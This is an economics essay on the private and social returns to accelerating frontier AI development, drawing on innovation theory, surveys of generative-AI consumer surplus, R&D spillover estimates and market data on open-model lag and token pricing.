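# Private and Social Returns to Speeding Up AI Development

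## What a month of acceleration is, and who gains from it

An AI developer can, within limits, finish its next model sooner by spending more on chips, electricity and staff. Finishing sooner brings gains and losses to the developer, its customers, its competitors, and members of the public who may never use the product. Economists who study innovation therefore distinguish private from social returns. The private return is what the developer that speeds up gains, net of its costs. The social return is the sum of the gains and losses to everyone affected, including that developer.

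The companies that matter most here are the frontier laboratories, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose one of them can pay to reach its next model a month sooner. Who would gain, and how much?

A month of acceleration means that a given level of AI capability arrives one month earlier than it otherwise would. The main difficulty is knowing when it would otherwise have arrived. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Ord points out that agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who started it in any one place probably only brought it forward. Ord calls such a change an advancement. Similarly, if three laboratories are within months of the same model, the first to finish has only brought it forward by some months, and crediting that laboratory with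 the model's whole value would overstate how much its speed was worth. Ord uses "speed-up" for a stronger change, a permanent rise in the rate of progress, as when a society does in 100 years what would have taken it 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

Each additional month of acceleration also takes more computing power than the last. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory that puts half of its computing power into research gets through this period in 18 months. Halving that share delays arrival only to 22.1 months, because total computing power doubles every six months regardless, and a slower laboratory does its later research with more of it. Arriving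 in 17 months takes a research share of about 60 percent, and arriving in 16 takes about 72 percent, with the extra computing power taken from serving customers or from safety research.

### Leads and shared advances

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. A shared advance happens when the whole field reaches a capability earlier and leads stay the same. Ordinary talk about "accelerating AI" does not distinguish between the two, although who gains depends heavily on which one happens.

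Suppose laboratory A will reach a capability in June and laboratory B will reach it in September. If only A pays to finish a month early, the best model in the world improves a month sooner and A's lead grows from three months to four, but B still finishes in September. If only B pays, it finishes in August, but the best model in the world improves no sooner. The whole field moves a month ahead only if both pay, with A finishing in May and B in August.

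When one laboratory gains a month, it can speed up the others too. B's engineers can study A's product, and B's investors may put in more money once they have seen it work. A might also publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That gives others the capability at once, though a rival may not be able to work out from the parameters alone how A produced them. In these cases, part of A's lead becomes a shared advance. But A's gain can also slow B down. If A gained its month by hiring B's best people, B may fall a month behind schedule, in which case the field as a whole has hardly advanced.

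The distinction matters to a laboratory's profits because a commercial prize depends on order of arrival. In Gan's model, when all the laboratories arrive earlier together, each one's chance of winning the prize is unchanged. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its research findings immediately, so none can get ahead by spending more.

### What goes into each return

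A laboratory that releases a model a month early can gain in three ways. It can sell to people who would not yet have bought any AI product, take customers from rivals, and receive income sooner that the model would have brought in anyway. For instance, existing subscribers might move to a more expensive plan in June instead of July. The private return is the total of these gains minus the cost of speeding up.

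Revenue from customers taken from rivals cancels out in the social sum, because the firm's gain equals the rivals' loss. Economists call this part of the gain business stealing, a term from Mankiw and Whinston's *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). The paper shows that if a new firm causes existing firms to produce less, its entry is worth more to the firm itself than to society. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, a study of 135 American metropolitan markets, notes that lower prices or greater variety can offset this effect. Those benefits go to users and should be counted as part of their gains.

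Users' own gain is the consumer surplus, which is the amount they would require to give up a product minus what they pay for it. If a programmer would want 300 dollars a month to go without a coding assistant that costs 20, the surplus is 280. The developer doesn't receive this surplus. Economists have tried to measure how much of an innovation's total value its maker usually keeps, called the capture share.

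Knowledge spills over too, because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everybody else, and because "knowledge is the most important input into knowledge" (Stiglitz 2008, *Economic Foundations of Intellectual Property Rights*). A training method that A discovers in May may save B, or a university group, months of work, but A gets nothing for that unless it can charge them.

Harms count against the benefits of acceleration. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) opens with a philanthropist whose grants speed up science. Faster progress makes people healthier and richer sooner, but it also brings forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer new bioweapons.

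The usual measure for the gravest harms is hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent over a year. A laboratory that adds to the hazard bears some of the danger itself, since a catastrophe would destroy its business too. The rest falls on others, and the laboratory does not count it. This uncounted part is the hazard externality. Speed does not always add hazard, however. In Gan's model, slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure at every level on the way, and which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

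### A month is worth the growth in benefits

Suppose a shared advance brings everything forward by a short time $d$. Let $q(t)$ be the benefits per year at time $t$ without the advance, leaving harms aside for now. Over a fixed window from now (time 0) to a later date $T$, total benefits without the advance are $\int_0^T q(t)\,dt$. With it, people at each moment get the benefits they would otherwise have had $d$ later, so the total is $\int_0^T q(t+d)\,dt = \int_d^{T+d} q(t)\,dt$.

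Both totals contain everything between $d$ and $T$. That stretch drops out when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a sliver gained at the end and a sliver lost at the beginning:

$$\int_T^{T+d} q(t)\,dt-\int_0^d q(t)\,dt \;\approx\; d\,\big[q(T)-q(0)\big]$$

The approximation is good as long as benefits change little within the time $d$. Ord derives this result for the whole future of humanity, but it holds for any fixed window.

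Suppose, for illustration, that benefits rise from 100 a year at the start of the window to 160 a year at the end. A month is a twelfth of a year, so having everything a month earlier is worth (160 − 100) / 12 = 5. Dividing the full 160 by twelve gives 13.3, which overstates the gain because it includes the 100 a year that was already there. If benefits had stood at 160 throughout, an extra month of progress would have been worth nothing, however valuable the technology.

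The path between the two endpoints matters only if later benefits are discounted, because growth late in the window then counts for less. If the rise from 100 to 160 is steady over ten years and the discount rate is 5 percent a year, the month is worth about 3.9 instead of 5.

This is also why the value of a month of acceleration depends so much on what kind of AI is coming. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. If benefits in the example had risen to 1,600 a year instead of 160, the month would be worth 125, twenty-five times as much.

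This calculation assumes that the end of the window stays fixed, however. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers the case where progress itself causes humanity's end, say through a technology that proves fatal soon after its discovery. A year's advance then moves the end a year closer. The gain at the end of the window disappears while the loss at the beginning remains, so in the numerical example a month's advance loses 100 / 12, or about 8.3, instead of gaining 5. If the end has an outside cause, such as the sun burning out, the original calculation still holds. The essay leaves open which kind of ending is more likely.

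### Two laboratories and one month

The formula describes a shared advance. Analyzing a lead requires counting each party's gains and losses separately. A small invented example shows that the private return can be higher or lower than the social return.

Laboratories A and B will both release comparable models on 1 July. A can pay 20 million dollars to release on 1 June instead. B keeps to its date, and the market from July onward divides as it would have without the change, so all the gains and losses from the earlier release fall in June. In the "near-copy" column, A's new model is slightly better than what people already use. In the "new use" column, it does a job that no earlier model could do, and A has published part of the method. All figures are in millions of dollars, after the cost of serving customers.

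| | Near-copy | New use |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: new customers | 4 | 9 |
| A: earlier income from its own customers | 6 | 1 |
| A: customers taken from B | 30 | 5 |
| A: cost of finishing early | −20 | −20 |
| **Private return** | **20** | **−5** |
| B: customers lost | −30 | −5 |
| Users: consumer surplus | 5 | 40 |
| Others: knowledge that spills over | 0 | 15 |
| **Social return** | **−5** | **45** |

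A will buy the near-copy month because it earns 20 by doing so, although the world as a whole ends up 5 worse off. It will turn down the new-use month because it would lose 5, even though the world would gain 45. A's motives are the same in both columns, as are the 10 it earns from its own sales, apart from what it takes from B, and the 20 it spends on hurrying. The columns differ in how much A takes from B and how much value goes to others.

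Now suppose B sees A's plans for the near-copy and pays 20 to release in June as well. Neither takes customers from the other. If each still earns the 10 from its own sales, each loses 10 overall. B prefers that to standing still and losing 30, so both laboratories release early, an outcome neither wanted. Formal models of races start from this kind of trap.

Even a small added risk of catastrophe can make the social return negative. Suppose the new-use month adds a 1-in-20,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs other people a trillion dollars. The expected loss is $50 million, which lowers the social return from $45 million to −$5 million. Nobody can directly observe such a small change in risk, so any estimate of a month's social return depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well.

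### Being first to know, and moving too early

For a long time, economists expected that inventors would usually invent too little, because they cannot charge for everything their inventions are worth to others. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found an effect that pushes them toward inventing too much.

Hirshleifer imagines a community of identical people who own claims to corn. Each person's claims will yield 200 units if next year is good and 80 if it is bad. If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, that person can sell their bad-year claims, which are about to become worthless, at the going price, buy more good-year claims, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. But Hirshleifer concludes that the community as a whole should be willing to pay nothing for the same news if it is announced to everyone before any trading. Prices would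 adjust at once, everyone would keep what they had, and there would be no more corn than before.

The result is less stark when people can produce as well as trade, because public news then helps them invest in the right crop. But the private gain from knowing first can still be much larger than the social gain. Hirshleifer applied this to inventors by separating an invention's technological effects, which are real improvements in what people can produce, from its pecuniary effects, which are shifts of wealth as prices change. Eli Whitney spent years trying, largely in vain, to enforce a patent on the cotton gin. But he was also the first to know that the gin was coming, and could have speculated in cotton or in the land that grew it. Hirshleifer conceded that limited wealth and imperfect markets restrict such speculation, and concluded only that there is no general presumption that inventors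 do too little. In the two-laboratory example, wealth shifts because one laboratory loses customers to the other rather than because prices change, but the transfer is still a private gain and not a social one.

Disagreement about who will win makes overspending worse. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs 100 dollars to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth 5 dollars to society. An owner who expects to make 90 dollars from the result will not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each sure of their own horse, will gladly pay for it together. Laboratories that are each confident of winning could overspend for the same reason.

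Barzel (1968) had already looked at the date of an innovation in *Optimal timing of innovations*, and Haddock restates the argument with farms in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*. A farmer's resources earn 200 a year in the East. An unclaimed plot in the West would return less than that today, but its return grows by 10 a year as the population there rises, and it reaches 200 in year t. The best plan for everyone is to leave the plot empty until then. But if the land belongs to whoever occupies it first, some farmer will accept 190 in the year before t to own all the later surplus, another will accept 180 the year before that, and so on backward. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the winner moves in ten years too soon, when the land returns only 100. The discounted losses before year t then equal the discounted surplus afterward, so competition for the land has used up everything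 it would have added.

A government can prevent a wasteful rush to claim land by holding the title and auctioning it. Haddock grants that ideas are harder, because nobody can auction an invention that hasn't been described yet, and no one would look for it without a reward. Patents that expire are a compromise. They reduce the reward, which justifies smaller losses in pursuing it, so the invention arrives later and closer to the best date. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2015), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, identify conditions under which firms patent too late as well as too early.

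The western plot gains value over time no matter who holds it, whereas in the shift formula, speeding up progress also brings its benefits forward. AI development resembles both cases. The benefits of a better model begin whenever it arrives, but computing power also becomes more plentiful each month, so one drawback of building the model sooner is that it takes a larger share of the available chips.

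## Surveys and historical statistics on what users gain and makers keep

Economists often say that innovators keep only 2 or 3 percent of the value of what they invent. That figure depends on a narrow definition of profit and comes from data on the whole American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, so it may not apply to AI. If it did, laboratories would have much too little incentive to speed up development, leaving aside any harms.

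### How much innovators kept, 1948–2001

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) starts with a simple model of an invention. Suppose a new machine cuts the cost of making a chair from $10 to $8, and competition had held the price at $10. If the inventor keeps a fraction α of the saving, the new price is 8 + 2α dollars. With α at 0.07, the chair sells for $8.14, so the inventor makes 14 cents and the buyer saves $1.86. The inventor's profit shrinks as imitators copy the machine or develop alternatives.

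Nobody publishes statistics on α, so Nordhaus inferred it from profit margins. If innovators keep a lot, margins should widen when productivity grows quickly and narrow when it grows slowly. When productivity grows at a steady rate $h$ and innovators' profits wear away at a rate λ, the extra margin $\mu$ settles at

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha h}{\lambda - h}$$

Nordhaus used official data on US nonfarm business and compared margins with productivity growth in eight ways. He assumed that λ was 20 percent a year, which fits the data on how long firms renew patents. His estimates of α ranged from about 6 to 10 percent, with a central value of 7 percent.

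That 7 percent is only the first year's share. It falls to 2.6 percent after five years and to less than 1 percent after ten, while buyers still benefit from the cheaper chairs. The share over an invention's whole life is the discounted value of the maker's profits divided by the discounted value of the total gains. At a discount rate of 10 percent, and ignoring economic growth, it is 0.07 × 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about 2.3 percent. Nordhaus also allows for 3 percent growth and gets 2.2 percent, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent across all the estimates.

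So 2.2 percent is the right figure to quote. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) attributes "around 3%" to Nordhaus, which is near the top of the range. Collis's slides for a talk, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, divide the gains of the twentieth century into 97 percent for consumers and 3 percent for firms, which Nordhaus did not find. The 2.2 percent includes only profit above the normal return on an investment of similar risk. By this measure, a company that spends a billion dollars on research and earns back the billion plus an ordinary return has kept nothing.

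There are other reasons not to rely on the exact number. Nordhaus had to assume the rate of decay because he could not estimate it from the same data. American productivity also benefits from foreign inventions, whose profits go abroad, and American inventions raise productivity elsewhere. The number is also an average across industries that vary widely. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farming became vastly more productive without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable.

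For a developer deciding whether to hurry, the first-year share may be a better guide than the lifetime share. If a rival would have made the same thing a month later, hurrying gives the public only one extra month of it, and that month falls when the maker's share is highest. The maker may also gain later profits that the rival would otherwise have earned. This is business stealing, which Nordhaus's method can't measure because it uses profits for the whole economy.

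Nordhaus also applied the estimate to the stock market of the late 1990s. The value of shares in computer, software and communications companies rose by about $5.8 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Faster technical progress could justify a rise that large only if the companies kept a very large share of the gains. If they kept 7 percent, it justified a rise of about $410 billion.

### What a dollar of research is worth to everyone

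Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, set aside who gets the gains and estimate their total. They imagine a country that stops all research for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. Every later level of productivity arrives a year late, so in every later year people are poorer by one year's growth. This is a shared advance run backward, and as in Ord's formula the loss depends on how fast benefits are growing. The ratio of what society gains from research to what it pays is

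$$\rho = \frac{g/r}{x/y}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of income per person, $r$ is the discount rate and $x/y$ is the share of national income that goes to research. For the United States, Jones and Summers use 1.8 percent growth, a 5 percent discount rate and a research share of 2.7 percent. A dollar of research then returns $13.30.

By the same calculation, losing one month's growth makes people 0.15 percent poorer in every later year, a loss worth 3 percent of a year's income today. A month of research costs a little over 0.2 percent of a year's income.

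This calculation credits research with all growth in income per person, which is generous. New ideas often need new machines to be useful, and including the cost of all investment that raises capital per worker lowers the return to $4.00. Benefits also take time to arrive, and with a 20-year delay, which Jones and Summers consider very conservative, the return is $4.90. Other corrections raise the return, because official statistics miss some improvements in products and most gains in health, and because other countries benefit too. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate and think $10 or even $20 is easy to defend.

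Business stealing cancels out in these totals. When one company does research, another may learn from it and may also lose customers. Measuring business stealing requires separating these two effects.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how close American firms were to each other in two ways. Firms were close in technology if they patented in the same classes, and close in the market if they sold in the same industries. A maker of camera sensors and a maker of medical scanners, for example, might hold similar patents but have no customers in common. For each firm, they added up the research of all the others, once weighted by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the market. Firms tended to have higher market value and productivity when others close to them in technology did more research. When market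 rivals did more research, a firm's market value tended to be lower but its productivity showed no clear difference, as one would expect if rivals' research takes away customers without affecting the firm's know-how. To help separate cause from coincidence, they used changes in federal and state tax breaks that made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and nearly tripled the number of firms, to 1,985. Their estimates of the yearly return on an extra dollar of research are simple enough to take apart:

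$$\text{social return} = 2.345 \times (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7\%$$

$$\text{private return} = 2.345 \times (0.015 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.086) = 13.6\%$$

Here 2.345 is the typical ratio of a firm's output to its accumulated research. A firm's output rises by 0.015 percent when its own research increases by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when its technological neighbors' research increases by 1 percent. Its market value falls by 0.086 percent when its market rivals do 1 percent more research, and the economists assume that half of this fall reflects lost sales and half reflects lower prices.

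The firm's own productivity contributes only about 3.5 of the 13.6 points of private return. The other 10 are sales taken from rivals. Most of these firms' incentive to do research therefore came from gains that are offset by rivals' losses in the social return. The research was still worth four times as much to society as to the firms, because so much knowledge spread beyond them. In the original sample the gap was narrower, with a social return of 55.0 percent and a private return of 20.7 percent. Both calculations are rough because they treat all firms as identical in size and in their links to others.

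Lucking and colleagues' estimate that the private return is about a quarter of the social return does not contradict Nordhaus's 2.2 percent, because the two ratios measure different things. They include the normal return and sales taken from competitors in the private return. Their social return counts firms' output but excludes the value customers get beyond the price they pay.

### Why past research is a poor guide to one month of AI

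All these numbers describe past research. Jones and Summers warn that $13.30 is the average over every dollar spent, and that an extra dollar may return less. Extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and early discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find. Under different assumptions about these effects, they get between $3.70 and $11.40 for the extra dollar. The low figure comes from a case in which doubling research raises its output by only 17 percent. A frontier laboratory that is already moving fast could be in a similar position, since in Gan's scenario each further month saved takes more computing power than the last.

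The imagined pause also stops everyone at once, so it says something about a shared advance and very little about a lead.

Growth statistics already include the damage that past inventions did, to the extent that it lowered output. But no invention in the American record caused a catastrophe on the scale that people fear from advanced AI, so an average over those inventions doesn't account for one. The averages could also be too low for AI, since they reflect growth of only 1.8 percent a year.

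### What people would want for a month without AI

For AI itself, the most direct evidence is the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They asked American adults who had used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude) whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw a single offer, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

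One answer reveals little about a person, but the share of people who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. The economists fitted a smooth curve to the answers. The median compensation is the price at which half would accept. The mean is the area under the curve between zero and $500, which adds up the share of users who still refuse at each successive dollar. The economists multiplied the mean by the number of American users and by twelve to get a yearly consumer surplus. They didn't subtract subscription fees, because a subscriber who gives up the tools also stops paying for them, and people presumably allow for that when they answer.

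The survey ran in July 2025, with 1,491 usable responses, and again in March 2026, with 1,908. Both samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean compensation for one month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation for one month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
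| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

(The text of the paper also gives $2.27 for the 2025 median, but the table of results has $3.39.)

In July 2025, half of users would have given up all of these tools for a month for less than the price of a coffee. By March 2026 the median valuation had more than tripled, but it was still only a tenth of the mean. The median was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for occasional ones, and use at work added about $9.

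Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, updated with a third survey, estimates the surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up 58 percent from a year earlier.

### The value of one month's advance

These totals are yearly rates of benefit at different dates, which is what the shift formula needs. Had everything about AI in the United States run one month ahead between July 2025 and March 2026, users would have gained

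$$\frac{172.3 - 116.2}{12} \approx 4.7 \text{ billion dollars}$$

over those eight months. Dividing the full $172.3 billion by twelve would overstate this threefold, at $14.4 billion.

The formula moves everything about AI forward by a month, so it assumes that people also sign up, find out what the tools are good for, and persuade their employers a month earlier. A laboratory that finishes a model early brings forward only the model. The $4.7 billion is therefore an upper bound on what better models contributed to the growth in this measure of surplus.

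If the number of users had stayed at its 2025 level, higher valuations alone would have added about $31 billion a year. New users at the old valuation would have added $19 billion, and the remaining $5 billion of the growth comes from the two together. Counting only the $31 billion lowers the value of the month to $2.6 billion. Even that is too much to credit to better models, since people also learn to get more out of a tool they already have. But some people signed up because the models had improved, and the $2.6 billion leaves out the value they added.

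The pattern reversed between March and July 2026. The number of users kept growing but, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the average valuation fell slightly. Models could still have improved, because people who join late may value AI less and pull the average down. One month's advance, by the shift formula, was worth only about $0.9 billion over those four months and $5.6 billion over the full year from July 2025.

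The growth between the first two surveys may also be smaller than it looks. To count users in July 2025, the economists took an adoption rate of 48 percent, which dates from February of that year. The same series had reached 55 percent by August. With 55 percent, the 2025 surplus would have been about $133 billion, and the month would be worth $3.3 billion instead of $4.7 billion. (The 2026 rate of 56 percent is from November 2025, so if adoption jumped again over the winter, some of that difference would come back.)

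### How far to trust the answers

Respondents in the survey did not have to give anything up, and they could turn down a hypothetical $500 without losing any money, which might inflate their answers. Hypothetical questions can also lower valuations. Collis reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the choice was real as when it was hypothetical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias probably affected both surveys alike, and that the change in valuations between them is therefore more reliable than the valuation from either one.

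That argument works only if the two surveys asked the question in the same way, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. In the slides, Collis, a co-author of the paper, shows the demand curve behind a mean of $98, and the offers on it stop at $400. The slides date that survey to the end of 2024, so it could be a different survey with the same result. But a smooth curve through the points on the slide has a median of roughly $3.60, very close to the paper's $3.39 for July 2025. If the data are the same, the 2025 mean leaves out everything between $400 and $500, and extending the curve to $500 adds about $17. Well over half of the rise from $98.00 to $124.50 would then come from the higher cap on offers. The value of the month would fall to about $3 billion, or to roughly $1.3 billion if the later adoption rate is also used.

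The cap matters so much because a small group of users accounts for much of the total. In March 2026, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at exactly $500, and they still contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean. If they wanted $1,000 each, the mean would be about $185 and the yearly surplus would be about $83 billion higher. The headline figure is therefore conservative in one sense, but nearly half of it comes from people whose actual valuation is unknown.

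The totals cover only users up to age 64 and leave out what companies gain from AI. Nearly half of the respondents used AI at work, and their answers reflect what they would personally lose without it, which may be much less than what their employers would lose.

These estimates also leave out harms. The form of the question matters here because each person considers giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that this approach can mislead when applied to social media. In experiments with college students and real money, TikTok and Instagram produced a positive surplus by the usual measure, but the total became negative when it included the harm to people who stay off the platforms. According to the Hamilton Project, a policy research group, the students would pay an average of $55 for four weeks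 of TikTok, but many used platforms they wished did not exist.

Some uses of AI could work like this. A job applicant may want a lot of money to go without a chatbot for a month because all the other applicants have one. If nobody had one, the applicant might be no worse off. The part of the applicant's valuation that comes from keeping up with other applicants is a kind of business stealing among users. The size of this effect for AI is unknown, and chatbots have many uses, such as explaining a medical letter, where nobody else loses anything.

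The comparison with what the makers earn is the weakest part of the paper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues set the surplus against $14.2 billion, which they describe as worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Their source, a press release from the research firm Gartner (2025), gives a July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models by all end users, including companies. A year later, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI models and platforms, a broader category, at $39 billion for 2025 and $64 billion for 2026. It expected the generative model portion to more than double in 2026.

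Even with current numbers, dividing revenue by consumer surplus would not show what share of the gains AI companies keep. Revenue includes sales to businesses, but consumer surplus leaves out the benefits to those businesses. Revenue also isn't profit, because the companies have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. Collis compares $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue and concludes that consumers got 93 percent of the gains. That calculation treats all revenue as a gain to the companies. Subtracting their costs would make their share even smaller, and possibly negative.

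The most important limit for a single laboratory, though, is that people were valuing the loss of every AI tool at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one. They suggest that the average user can easily switch. Someone who wants $124.50 to give up all of them might therefore want very little to give up just one. If a laboratory releases a better model a month before its rivals, users gain only the difference between that model and the next best for that month, and the survey did not measure the value of that difference.

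## Market data on how long a lead lasts and what it earns

A frontier laboratory's lead over its closest competitor now tends to last weeks, and models that anyone can download trail the best ones by four to ten months. The earnings from a lead are harder to estimate because most available figures cover a laboratory's whole business, not just the part that depends on being early.

### How far behind the followers are

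In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the lags. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a lag of three months.

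"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. To account for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers recalculated them from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required an outright higher score, the lag grew to six months. Open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the top score rises by about 14 points a year, so this gap suggests a similar lag of roughly seven months.

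The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to reach each score a closed model had already reached. They took four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see. Developers of open models may be training toward the public tests. Part of the difference could also come from the companies that host open models for private testing, since their copies sometimes perform worse than they should.

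In October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems), according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's previous model, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. In a long attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025.

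All of these estimates measure from a model's release, and laboratories don't always release their best models. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the laboratory was seven months ahead. Open developers could also be holding models back, which would make the measured lag longer than the real one. The estimates also cover only gaps that have already closed. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability seen in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

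But a laboratory's nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory, and the gaps between closed laboratories are much shorter. On Epoch's scale, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 23 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks later. The margins of error on these scores span about ten points, so it isn't clear which laboratory was ahead.

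### What customers pay for

The best evidence on prices comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Both charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 over two years, or about 25 percent a month. Nordhaus assumed that an innovator's profits shrink by 20 percent a year. The two rates measure different things, since more efficient models and chips also lower prices, but a laboratory that stopped improving its model would soon face far cheaper equivalents.

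Laboratories mostly respond with new models rather than price changes. The price of a closed model usually stayed at its launch level throughout the model's life, and a new version often cost about the same as the one before. The average price that customers paid per token stayed fairly steady through 2025 while the models they used got better, so much of the benefit of each new version went to users.

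Models didn't stay popular for long either. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of all use. In September the same ten had about 30 percent, and in February none of them had been released. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

Open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Even so, their share of tokens rose only from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. If closed models sold three quarters of the tokens at ten times the price, they would have earned about 97 percent of the revenue. The discount varied widely in 2026. AISI compared open and closed models on hacking tasks that both always solved, and found one open model about 60 percent cheaper than the closed model it matched and another about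 98 percent cheaper.

Demirer and colleagues compared models with equal scores, so this premium was not a reward for being ahead on those scores. Customers must have been paying for something else, such as privacy, support, a familiar name, or abilities that the benchmarks miss. The longer lag on private benchmarks makes the last of these plausible.

Many customers also don't need the best model. At least 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored well below the top one. Programmers chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted translations mostly used weaker and cheaper ones. A lead at the frontier therefore earns money in only part of the market.

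Within that part, however, winning a customer may be worth a lot, because it usually means winning nearly all of that firm's business. In any given month, more than half of the firms on Azure used a single model, and most of the others gave one model over 90 percent of their work. The Azure data can't show how easily firms switch between laboratories, because OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models there.

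### Whose customers a new model takes

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looked at daily use on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. A month's head start is therefore long enough for many customers to switch.

The releases differed in whether they drew use away from existing models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of competing models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, quickly became more popular than comparable models, but their use did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, also seemed to enlarge the market, although Google at first offered it free and limited how much each developer could use.

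Demirer and colleagues later found that Claude 4 Sonnet likewise replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the same price. In the accounts of the two imaginary laboratories, the extra income from A's own customers is close to zero unless they use more tokens, and the gain goes to the users.

Little business stealing was apparent, but OpenRouter's rapid growth may have hidden some. Its usage rose from around 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to over 250 billion in April. When a market is growing that fast, a company can lose customers it would otherwise have won without its sales falling. When xAI released a cheap coding model in August 2025, Google and Anthropic lost a good deal of market share, but use of their models did not immediately drop.

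The charts also can't show what would have happened without a release. If Anthropic had kept selling Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some of its customers might have moved to Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later. Keeping them from Google would also be business stealing, so business stealing can still be the main motive for a release that doesn't visibly take anyone's customers. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, with sales of about $200,000 a day in April 2025, and programmers and role-playing apps make up an unusually large share of its traffic.

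OpenAI's revenue in 2026 gives some idea of what a disappointing model costs. In July its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose by more than 20 percent in a single month, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's finance chief credited its GPT-5.6 models and two other products. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November, the same as two months before and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. The report's anonymous sources at least partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

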